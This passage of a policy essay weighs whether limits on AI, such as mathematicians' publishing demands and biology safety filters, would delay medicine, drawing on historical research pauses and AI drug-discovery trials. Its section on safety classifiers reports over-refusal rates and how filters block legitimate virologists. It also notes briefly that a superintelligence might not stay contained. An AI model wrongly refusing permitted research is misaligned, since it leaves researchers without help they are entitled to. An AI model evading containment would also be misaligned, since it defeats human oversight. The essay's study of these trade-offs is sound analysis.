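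AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026, after reading more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group asked AI companies "to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", but it did not expect them to stop, so most of its advice was about how to handle the results. It said companies should release them as soon as possible, in readable form, with the prompts, the estimated cost and, where possible, a proof that a computer can check. It also said they should disclose how many problems of similar difficulty their models had failed to solve, and help pay for efforts to understand the proofs.

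On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files at once. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company (*AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, 2026).

A company could grant all of these requests about mathematics and still train its next model on schedule and sell it to hospitals. It would produce fewer theorems, so any harm to medicine would have to come mainly from the loss of theorems that would have led to medical tools.

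Some mathematicians wanted to slow AI more broadly. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argued that mathematicians were independent of the companies and could see more clearly than most scientists that this speed was very worrying. If a government responded to the letter by capping AI training, the cap would also affect medicine, because the two fields share a model. That effect would result from the cap rather than from anything mathematicians want for mathematics.

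### How critics replied

No prominent critic appears to have argued that the mathematicians' demands would delay medicine. The best-known replies were about what mathematics is for and who should adapt.

In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) drew on the French writer Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. People notice what a change takes from them and overlook benefits that have not yet appeared. Cowen expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economic science, most of which economists cannot foresee. He did not mention medicine, but one could apply the same reasoning to it, much as Andreessen does when he counts the unidentified victims of slow technology.

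Unseen benefits can be cited equally against every restriction, so anyone who cites them against a rule on publishing proofs still has to explain how the rule would keep a treatment from a patient. Cowen argued that mathematicians could protect understanding themselves, by giving pay and promotion to people who explain what an AI has proved. He thought it odd to complain so early, but he was not really attacking a rule.

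Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, found the complaint puzzling for another reason. Mathematicians had chosen the benchmark, attached a million-dollar prize to it and never excluded computers. They had also celebrated when Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems, and students remain free to work on a problem someone else has solved. Gans was wrong to add that nobody had complained before the AI succeeded. Alper and colleagues had objected three months earlier to companies using mathematical tasks as advertisements for general reasoning. The comparison with Perelman also overlooks that he understood his own proof and could explain it.

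Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, made a bolder case in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, so computer-checked machine proofs give them more to build on. He compared the change to satellite navigation, which made the old skill of finding longitude unnecessary. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, criticised the declaration on different grounds. He argued that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published, so it was strange to blame machines for being good at producing them.

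Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objected to the suggestion that understanding is the proper goal and solving problems only a means to it. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, lean towards the opposite view, and he thought mathematics had benefited from having both kinds. He was not against limits, however. He joined AGMAI, which twelve days after his post asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on their own models.

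### Whether the theorems would have helped patients

OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that one of its internal models had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and wrote that discoveries in mathematics "may result in a wide range of applications". It did not name any medical applications.

The Navier–Stokes proof is a good test, because engineers already use the equations to work out how blood flows through medical devices. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, specialists told Kovac to expect little immediate change. The equations were always an approximation, and the fluid in the proof behaves so artificially that it almost certainly has no counterpart in a real system. A company designing a heart pump can therefore use the same software as before. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering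 company that specialises in turbulence, thought the proof might eventually contribute to better simulations. He said aircraft makers spend roughly half their development time and money on physical prototypes because the software is so poor. Better software might help makers of medical devices in the same way, although the proof does not itself provide it.

Mathematicians had also learned little from it by late September. James Maynard, another of the medallists, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, said, "The paper is not written for humans."

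This matters for medicine if people need to understand a result before they can use it. Nguyen thinks they often don't need to. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) thinks that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack the understanding can't work out which question they need answered.

Both can be right about different results. A faster algorithm for comparing genomes would run on a hospital's computers even if nobody knew why it was faster. But the history of the CT scanner supports Cohn. Johann Radon worked out the necessary mathematics in 1917, and decades later Allan Cormack, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, had to solve the problem again because he did not know about Radon's paper. A present-day language model might well have found the paper for him, but publishing norms would not stop people from using such a model.

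AGMAI's advice on releasing proofs could therefore speed up their use in other fields, because an engineer or a medical physicist would need a clear introduction, a precise statement of the theorem and references to related work. The request to stop testing hard problems would have the opposite effect, since nobody can use a theorem that a model never finds. The loss to medicine is impossible to estimate, but the 2026 results so far give little reason to think it would be large.

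### Whether mathematical skill carries over

Companies have another reason to care about mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that people in business were coming to see combining machine learning with mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. If they are right, training AI on proofs could eventually produce a better research assistant for biologists.

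Mathematics is well suited to training AI models because a computer can check a formal proof without human help. A company can generate problems, let the model attempt them and reward it for correct answers, as often as it likes. Alper and colleagues describe this process, but they call it an assumption that the resulting skills extend to general reasoning.

Huan, Li and colleagues tested that assumption in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They compared more than 20 models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and ordinary instructions, and found that most models that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often reduced its general ability. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct answer it found itself,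 the improvement carried over to other subjects.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found similarly mixed results in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models improved readily at mathematics, coding and science when they practised on other subjects, but improved much less at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables unless they practised on those tasks directly. The researchers attributed the difference to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the models' earlier training.

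Some skill therefore carries over, at least with reinforcement learning, which the leading companies use heavily. The experiments used models that were small even when the studies came out, and today's frontier models may transfer more. But the tests had known answers, and a model that does better on a science exam may also be better at analysing a trial without being able to supply, by reasoning alone, a measurement that nobody has made. Pierson and Javorsky both describe this obstacle in cancer research.

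Even if training on mathematics greatly improved models' work in medicine, the mathematicians' requests would do medicine little harm, because they would leave nearly all of that training in place. Norms about publishing apply after a model has found a proof. A company that stopped testing its models on famous open problems could still train them on solved problems and computer-generated ones. Requiring authors' consent would remove some papers from the training data, but companies would still have those problems to train on. Only a ban on training models on mathematics would prevent the transfer, and neither the Leiden group nor the medallists proposed one.

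A boycott might affect other fields by changing where mathematicians work. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians have been leaving universities for OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Some of them presumably improve models that scientists in other fields will use, and those models might improve more slowly if enough mathematicians left the companies. Those mathematicians might also move to medical imaging or the study of epidemics, though mathematicians who turn down an AI company may return to mathematics instead.

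### When the danger and the benefit share a field

Biology is a harder case because safeguards there can affect medical research directly. The filters that companies use against biological weapons can block legitimate researchers, especially those who work on viruses, toxins, vaccines or gene therapy, which often uses modified viruses to carry genes into cells. Many of these filters are classifiers, separate programs that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

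Wrongful refusals can be rare across all users. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested classifiers meant to block dangerous scientific questions. Their first version resisted attack well but blocked too many harmless requests. A later version stopped more than 95% of automated attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 14% for the unprotected model, and raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a system that refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

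Those averages are a poor measure of the effect on biologists, since most people never ask about pathogens. Suppose that 2% of requests concern biology and that all the wrongful refusals fall on them. A rate of 0.38% across all users would then mean that 19% of biology requests were wrongly refused, and a rate of 0.05% would mean 2.5%. The share could be higher for a virologist. The figures still show that engineers can greatly reduce wrongful refusals without giving up the protection, which supports the view that Anthropic could have built a narrower filter for Fable 5 with more time.

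Models refuse more often in tests that concentrate on sensitive subjects. In 2025 Scale AI published FORTRESS, a test that pairs dangerous questions about weapons, terrorism and crime with harmless questions on similar topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about a fifth of the harmless questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer than one in fifty, but it also gave far more help with the dangerous ones. Both models are long out of date, and the test covers much more than biology, so these exact rates can't be used to predict how often a vaccine researcher would be refused today.

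Researchers' complaints are easier to find than any measure of what they lost. One example is Pierson's complaint about the block on biology questions in Fable 5, though the older models were still available. The block left cancer researchers worse off than an unfiltered release would have, but no worse off than if Anthropic had held the model back until it thought it safe. They could also still use Fable 5 for programming.

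How much a refusal delays research also depends on how the researcher works. Someone with a single question can rephrase it, try another company's model or look in a textbook, and may lose only a few minutes. A laboratory that leaves an agent to analyse data overnight may lose hours if the agent stops at the first mention of a virus. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the research time lost in either case, or of any resulting delay to a treatment. If researchers can easily get the answer elsewhere, so can some of the people the safeguard was meant to stop.

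The usual remedy is to give vetted users more access. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a programme to give approved institutions a less restricted version for work in biodefence and the life sciences. The company looks at who the applicants are, what they want to do and how they control access, and it can keep its strictest blocks in place even for those it approves.

Such a scheme suits a drug company with a legal department better than a doctoral student or a small hospital in a poor country, who may have equally good reasons to ask. It also cannot exclude every dangerous person. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and he would presumably have passed the vetting. Companies can reduce that risk by keeping records of what approved users ask. Quick approval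 would ease the burden on everyone else, since a six-week wait for permission may harm an urgent project more than the filter itself does.

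## What earlier restrictions on research did to medical progress

Nobody has measured how long a limit on AI delays a treatment. But scientists and governments have restricted medical research before, and economists have tried to estimate the effects of some of those restrictions. Four American cases are especially useful because they differ so much in how long they lasted and how much research they covered.

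| Restriction | What it stopped | How long it lasted | Available comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | July 1974 to February 1975, followed by safety guidelines | None |
| Stem cell funding limit | Federal money for research on new lines of human embryonic stem cells | August 2001 to March 2009 | Other countries and another new field of biology |
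| Gain-of-function pause | Federal money for experiments likely to make three kinds of virus more dangerous | October 2014 to December 2017 | None |
| 1962 drug amendments | Sale of new drugs without proof that they work | Still in force | Earlier years and Britain |

### Recombinant DNA and human insulin

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumours into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor on a summer course feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and she dropped the experiment. Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped to copy animal genes in bacteria. This work made biologists more worried about accidents, but it also suggested that bacteria could manufacture drugs, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's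 Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to halt two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other used DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The halt was voluntary, but everyone observed it, as Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The halt ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume under precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on those recommendations in 1976.

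Herbert Boyer, who helped invent the recombinant DNA technique, co-founded Genentech in 1976. The company announced in 1978 that its bacteria had made human insulin, and the FDA approved the drug in October 1982, less than eight years after the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments ended. Even if the seven-month moratorium delayed the drug by a full seven months, patients would otherwise have had it in the spring of 1982. The true delay was probably shorter, because the moratorium covered only some experiments and people went on preparing to use the technique. Stanford, for example, applied for a patent on it in November 1974, while the moratorium was in force.

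The guidelines probably affected work on insulin more than the moratorium did. They were strict about copying natural human genes, so a Harvard team took its work to a high-security laboratory in England, where rat DNA contaminated the samples. Yi notes that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules in their hurry to copy the gene. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines treated more leniently. The rules may therefore have affected which team succeeded first more than they affected the timing.

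The recombinant DNA moratorium is weak evidence that pauses are harmless. Every laboratory observed it, so there were no unrestricted laboratories for comparison. People with diabetes could also use insulin from pigs and cattle while they waited, so a delay harmed them much less than it would harm patients with an untreatable disease.

The moratorium did not prevent a disaster either, since the dangers that Berg's group feared turned out to be almost nonexistent. Grace found other benefits. Laboratories became more careful with microbes, and Berg thought the scientists' openness had won them public trust. Lawyers at Asilomar had warned the scientists that less well-informed people would step in if they did not act (Connecticut Public, 2025), and Congress never passed a law on the research.

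James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By 1977 the controversy left Berg hardly any time for research, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. The moratorium might have kept the controversy from being worse, or it might have helped to start it.

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for about seven months in 1976 and 1977. A review board made up mostly of non-scientists then set conditions for resuming them. In the Hebrew-language article *America in a Test Tube 7*, Blizovsky (2026) draws the lesson for AI that innovation, safety and democracy do not have to conflict. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The halt evidently didn't prevent this, though a city with both Harvard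 and MIT might have become one anyway.

### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Economists know much more about the stem cell limit because other countries did not adopt it. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money for that work.

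In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern estimated how much research the United States lost. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, also discovered in 1998, that Bush's policy did not affect. If American work on stem cells fell behind foreign work while American work on RNA interference did not, the policy was the likely cause.

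American stem cell research was 35% to 40% below the expected level. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and narrowed to an average of 29% between 2004 and 2007. By 2007, American output was no longer distinguishable from the expected level.

Researchers had found ways around the limit. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, and other institutions only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, though it had to keep the work physically separate from anything the government funded. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. State funding arrived too late to explain the start of the recovery.

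The shortfall of 35% to 40% does not measure how much treatments slowed down. If a laboratory in Israel or Singapore did an experiment that an American one would otherwise have done, the American shortfall grew but patients lost little. Some American researchers probably also switched to animal or adult stem cells. When Furman and colleagues used research on animal and adult stem cells as the comparison, the American gap was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They preferred RNA interference research as the comparison because the policy may have affected all stem cell research.

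The government had never funded research on human embryonic stem cells before, so Bush was adding money as well as restricting its use. Federal agencies spent about $24 million on it in 2005. Researchers therefore fell short only of what they might have done with fewer conditions.

While the limit was still in force, researchers found a substitute for embryonic stem cells that nobody could have counted on in 2001. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic ones, and in 2007 his team and Thomson's each did the same with human cells. Supporters of the limit could now argue that medicine did not need to destroy embryos. But Yamanaka had relied on embryonic stem cell research to find the right genes, by looking at which ones were active in those cells.

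Treatments were slow to develop even where the limit did not apply. Geron, a company that had funded Thomson, used private money and one of the older cell lines to work on a treatment for spinal cord injury. It treated its first patient in 2010, twelve years after Thomson's discovery, and ended the programme a year later to save money.

### Viruses that might cause a pandemic

Gain-of-function research here means altering a virus in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. Two laboratories did this with H5N1 bird flu to learn which mutations health officials should watch for. In early 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work, but the pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*.

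The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* says that the pause covered all federal agencies, but that agency heads could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause affected 21 projects funded by the NIH, which later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, once the government had a system for reviewing such proposals, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes.

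Nobody appears to have estimated whether this pause delayed a vaccine or a drug. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?*, argued that the promised benefits of the H5N1 experiments had not yet materialised. If so, the pause did little to delay medical progress. But by then American funding had been frozen for more than two years, which made benefits less likely to appear.

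Vaccine research could come close to the research covered by the pause. Ping and colleagues (2015), who wanted to make vaccine viruses grow better, noted in *Development of high-yield influenza A virus vaccine viruses* that they had finished all their experiments before the pause began. A similar team starting later might have had to ask whether it could continue.

Other vaccine research continued. During the pause, NIH scientists and their collaborators found a change to the spike protein of the MERS virus that holds it in the shape that best provokes immunity. Moderna and Pfizer used the same change in their Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. A ban on all coronavirus research between 2014 and 2017 could have delayed those vaccines.

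When the government resumed funding, it required applicants to show that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, thinks this defines a substitute too narrowly, because a different experiment may serve the same purpose. For example, money for a dangerous flu experiment might protect more people if spent on research into a broader vaccine, even though that research would not identify the same mutations.

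### The drug lag

The largest losses economists have found came from a rule about selling drugs. Congress passed the rule in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe, and the 1962 amendments also required them to prove that it worked.

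In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs introduced before and after the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced about 40 a year before them and about 16 a year afterwards. His statistical model predicted 41 a year if the law had stayed the same, according to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, which is strongly critical of the FDA. Peltzman found little sign that the share of ineffective drugs had fallen, and concluded that consumers had lost more from the amendments than they had gained. Development had also become slower and more expensive. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute put the cost of developing a new drug at $24 million by 1976, at least ten times as much as in the early 1960s.

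These findings had an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy experts, according to an earlier essay on the Cato Institute's website. One weakness is that Peltzman relied mainly on a comparison with the past. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and chemists may have been running out of easy discoveries. Economists later compared the United States with Britain because Britain's rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American rules may therefore have doubled the cost of a new drug, but they do not explain the whole decline.

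The number of new drugs is also a poor measure of health. The FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products that had gone on sale before the amendments and found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Patients lost nothing medically when companies stopped introducing ineffective drugs like these.

The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to count the deaths caused by restricting a drug or by allowing it. British doctors could prescribe it from 1970, but American doctors could not. In 1975 a large trial suggested that it prevented deaths after heart attacks, which would mean that some Americans had died for lack of it. By then doctors had also found that it could damage the eyes badly enough to cause blindness, and its maker soon withdrew it from general use.

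Critics of the FDA still make this argument, including Charles Hooper and David Henderson, whom Econlib quotes blaming the 1962 law for "six decades of lost lives". In *Two Thalidomide Disasters* they call the law a bigger tragedy than thalidomide. Like Andreessen, they are counting people whom nobody can identify. But there is good evidence that faster approval can matter enormously. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

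### What made a restriction costly

The drug amendments delayed new treatments partly because they applied at the last step. Each month a regulator spends reviewing a drug that is ready for patients delays its arrival by a month. A month lost at the start of research may delay treatment less, because the laboratory may make up some of the time or the project may fail for other reasons. The amendments also covered every new drug, so a company could not avoid them by switching to another disease or type of molecule.

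Longer restrictions did not always slow research more. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than five times as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium, but it affected a few projects on three kinds of virus, and most vaccine research continued. The stem cell limit lasted more than seven years, but its measured effect was greatest in the first three, which researchers needed to find other funding and partners. A short halt can therefore do more harm per month than a long one if it ends before researchers have adapted.

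The announced length of a restriction is also an unreliable guide to how long it will last. The influenza researchers who agreed to a 60-day pause in 2012 stopped for at least four times as long. By contrast, the NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines as evidence of safety accumulated.

Work abroad reduced the harm that the stem cell limit did to medical progress, because a discovery in Kyoto was as useful to American patients as one in Wisconsin. It also avoided the objection to spending American taxes on destroying embryos. Moving research abroad would help less when the concern is a virus that could escape from any laboratory, because the danger would move with the experiment.

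Public trust may offset some of the harm from restrictions, but it is the hardest benefit to measure. Patients are more likely to take a drug if they know it had to pass a test. Grace's account suggests that biologists gained similar trust by restricting themselves. *Taking responsibility*, the Center for Genetics and Society's article for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, argues that this kind of self-government protected scientists' independence in the short run but led to distrust in the long run.

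### Asilomar as a model for AI

The Future of Life Institute chose Asilomar for a 2017 conference on AI, which produced a set of principles for AI development. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* draws the lesson that oversight and innovation can go together. Blue and Hogan (2024), however, argued that the institute had copied the faults of the original Asilomar conference, including an invitation-only meeting at which experts set the terms before anyone else had a say.

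In 2026, comparisons with earlier research restrictions were mostly about whether competitors could stop together. Fountain asked on NPR, in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026), whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example, given that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described the same problem in July. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought agreement on AI could be even harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear treaties.

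The biologists had several advantages over AI companies, which have private money and powerful rivals. The biologists' field was small, and most of them depended on a few public funders who could later enforce the guidelines. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary agreement like Asilomar would be harder to reach today, partly because competition and commercial pressure have grown. The insulin race supports his view, since researchers broke the new rules within about a year of their introduction.

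Asilomar is an even weaker guide to how restricting AI would affect medicine. The moratorium, the stem cell limit and the gain-of-function pause each restricted one technique or a few experiments, and biologists could turn to others. A limit on frontier models would affect a tool that chemists, geneticists and trial statisticians all use, so it could slow medical research in several ways at once. It would be closer in breadth to the 1962 amendments, but it would affect a much earlier stage of drug development, where a delay is likely to hold up patients' treatment by less. Researchers could also keep using the models they already had. None of the four cases combines these features, so none provides an estimate of how many deaths a pause in AI would cause.

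The biologists could also test for danger more safely than AI developers can. In the late 1970s, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria inside a high-security laboratory and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less dangerous than the virus, which helped to justify looser rules. Developers can test today's models for dangerous behaviour, but they cannot be sure that a laboratory would contain a superintelligence while they tested it.

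## What AI has delivered in medicine

AI's record in medicine so far is some guide to how much patients would lose from a limit on it. By late 2026 regulators had not approved any drug that most people in the field would call AI-discovered, meaning that AI did much of the work to identify its target or to find or design its molecule. A few candidates were in the last phase of trials or had passed it. AI had achieved more in hospitals, where a trial in over 100,000 women found that it helps radiologists detect breast cancer.

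Nearly all these results came from specialised models, which a limit on training new frontier models would not have affected. General models have done best at diagnosis, where most of the evidence comes from written cases.

### Counting AI-discovered drugs

Neither the FDA nor the public trial registries record whether AI helped to discover a drug, so every count depends on how its compilers define an AI-discovered drug. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a study by Haque and Sai-Palm for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counts "AI-enabled" treatments, a broad term that can cover drugs for which AI only helped to choose the target or plan the trial. By December 2025, 117 of these had entered human trials, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight Phase 2.

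IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that advises drug companies on AI, also cites a tracker that counted more than 173 AI-designed drugs in trials in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. Drugs take years to prepare for trials, so some of this steep rise probably comes from companies relabelling older projects.

These are some of the best-known candidates, including several that failed:

| Drug and developer | Disease | What the software did | Position in late 2026 |
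|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Helped to design a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine | Lung fibrosis | Proposed the target and designed the molecule | In Phase 3 since September 2026 |
| GB-0895, Generate:Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Engineered an antibody for a known target | In Phase 3 since December 2025 |
| REC-4881, Recursion | Inherited bowel polyps | Matched an existing compound to the disease | In Phase 2 |
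| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Dropped in May 2025 after Phase 2 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Proposed the target | Failed in Phase 2 in April 2023 |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Designed the molecule | Dropped by January 2022 after Phase 1 |

*On the Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) stated that no AI-discovered drug had won approval, and IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (October 2026) repeated this. The claim depends on how "AI-discovered" is defined, since the software company Schrödinger helped to design ivosidenib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2018, by modelling how molecules bind to proteins.

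The usual definition also leaves out what may be AI's most valuable contribution to drug treatment so far. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used its software to search for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients, it reduced deaths by about an eighth. Because the drug already existed and doctors knew its side effects, patients could benefit within months. Doctors might well have tried it anyway, since they were testing many drugs that calm the immune system. The software was a specialised system that organised biomedical findings, and no limit on frontier models would have stopped it.

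### Success rates in trials

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) published the first estimate of these drugs' success rates. Among molecules from companies built around AI, 80–90% passed Phase 1 and about 40% passed Phase 2, compared with industry averages of 52% and 29%. If the new rates held and the later stages went as usual, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs that entered trials would reach the market, compared with 8% of all drugs, and patients would gain more from that increase than from a slightly faster start.

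The Phase 2 rate is very uncertain, however, because only ten molecules had completed that phase, of which four had succeeded. Ten ordinary drugs, each with a 29% chance of success, would do at least as well about a third of the time. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data firm PitchBook also found a 40% rate, but from only ten completed trials, which may well be the same ones.

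The Phase 1 rate is based on more molecules, and Jayatunga and colleagues take it as a sign that AI is good at finding molecules that behave like drugs in the body. That is plausible, but the rate may also be high because a start-up with one or two products is more eager than a large company to continue after a mediocre first trial, and continuing counts as success.

Newer figures for Phase 2 are less encouraging. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials for drug makers, checked which programmes had used AI rather than relying on companies' claims. Those programmes succeeded in Phase 2 about as often as similar programmes without AI. Too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. The group was small, and the only improvement IQVIA saw was at smaller companies. Success rates across the industry had not changed since the previous year.

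So few AI-developed candidates have Phase 3 results that any estimate of their overall success rate, including Goldman Sachs's 10%, relies on an assumption about that last stage. AI also has not visibly increased the supply of new drugs. The total number in development worldwide has probably been fairly flat for the past few years, according to a count by the data company Citeline, reported in BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*.

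A ProMarket article suggests that one reason for the pattern is that investors have crowded into designing molecules. This was never the main obstacle, because a better-designed molecule is still useless if it acts on the wrong target.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug for which AI proposed both the target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

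*An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the two in-house systems that Insilico used. PandaOmics ranked possible targets using data on diseased tissue, published papers and patents, and placed TNIK, a signalling protein, first among the kinases. Chemistry42 then ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would block TNIK. People still had to make and test the molecules, and Insilico says it typically synthesises 60 to 200 for each project.

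*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico Medicine then ran a Phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China, and Nature Medicine published the results in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath. The company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial* (2026) reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

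The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 millilitres, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. A real gain of 98 millilitres would therefore matter, especially in a disease that normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so the true average gain could plausibly have been anywhere from 11 to 186 millilitres, a range that overlapped with the placebo group's.

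The dropouts are another weakness. Only 67% of patients on the highest dose finished treatment, compared with 88% on the placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease that can affect the liver. If the people who left were doing worse than those who stayed, the average could overstate the drug's benefit. Twelve weeks is also a short time to judge a treatment that patients would take for years.

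Insilico's Phase 3 trial should resolve much of this, because it will compare once-daily rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. IntuitionLabs reports that the first patient took the drug on 9 September 2026.

PandaOmics and Chemistry42 are specialised systems, and Insilico had chosen the molecule and begun human trials before OpenAI released GPT-4. If every company had followed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause, the drug would probably be at the same stage today.

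### Zasocitinib and the dispute over what counts as AI

Zasocitinib is much closer to reaching patients. It blocks a protein called TYK2 to treat psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes red, scaly patches of skin. In two Phase 3 trials, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Pharmacally's *Takeda's Oral TYK2 Inhibitor Zasocitinib Delivers Strong Phase 3 Results*. The same was true of 11–13% of patients on a placebo and about 30% on apremilast, an older pill.

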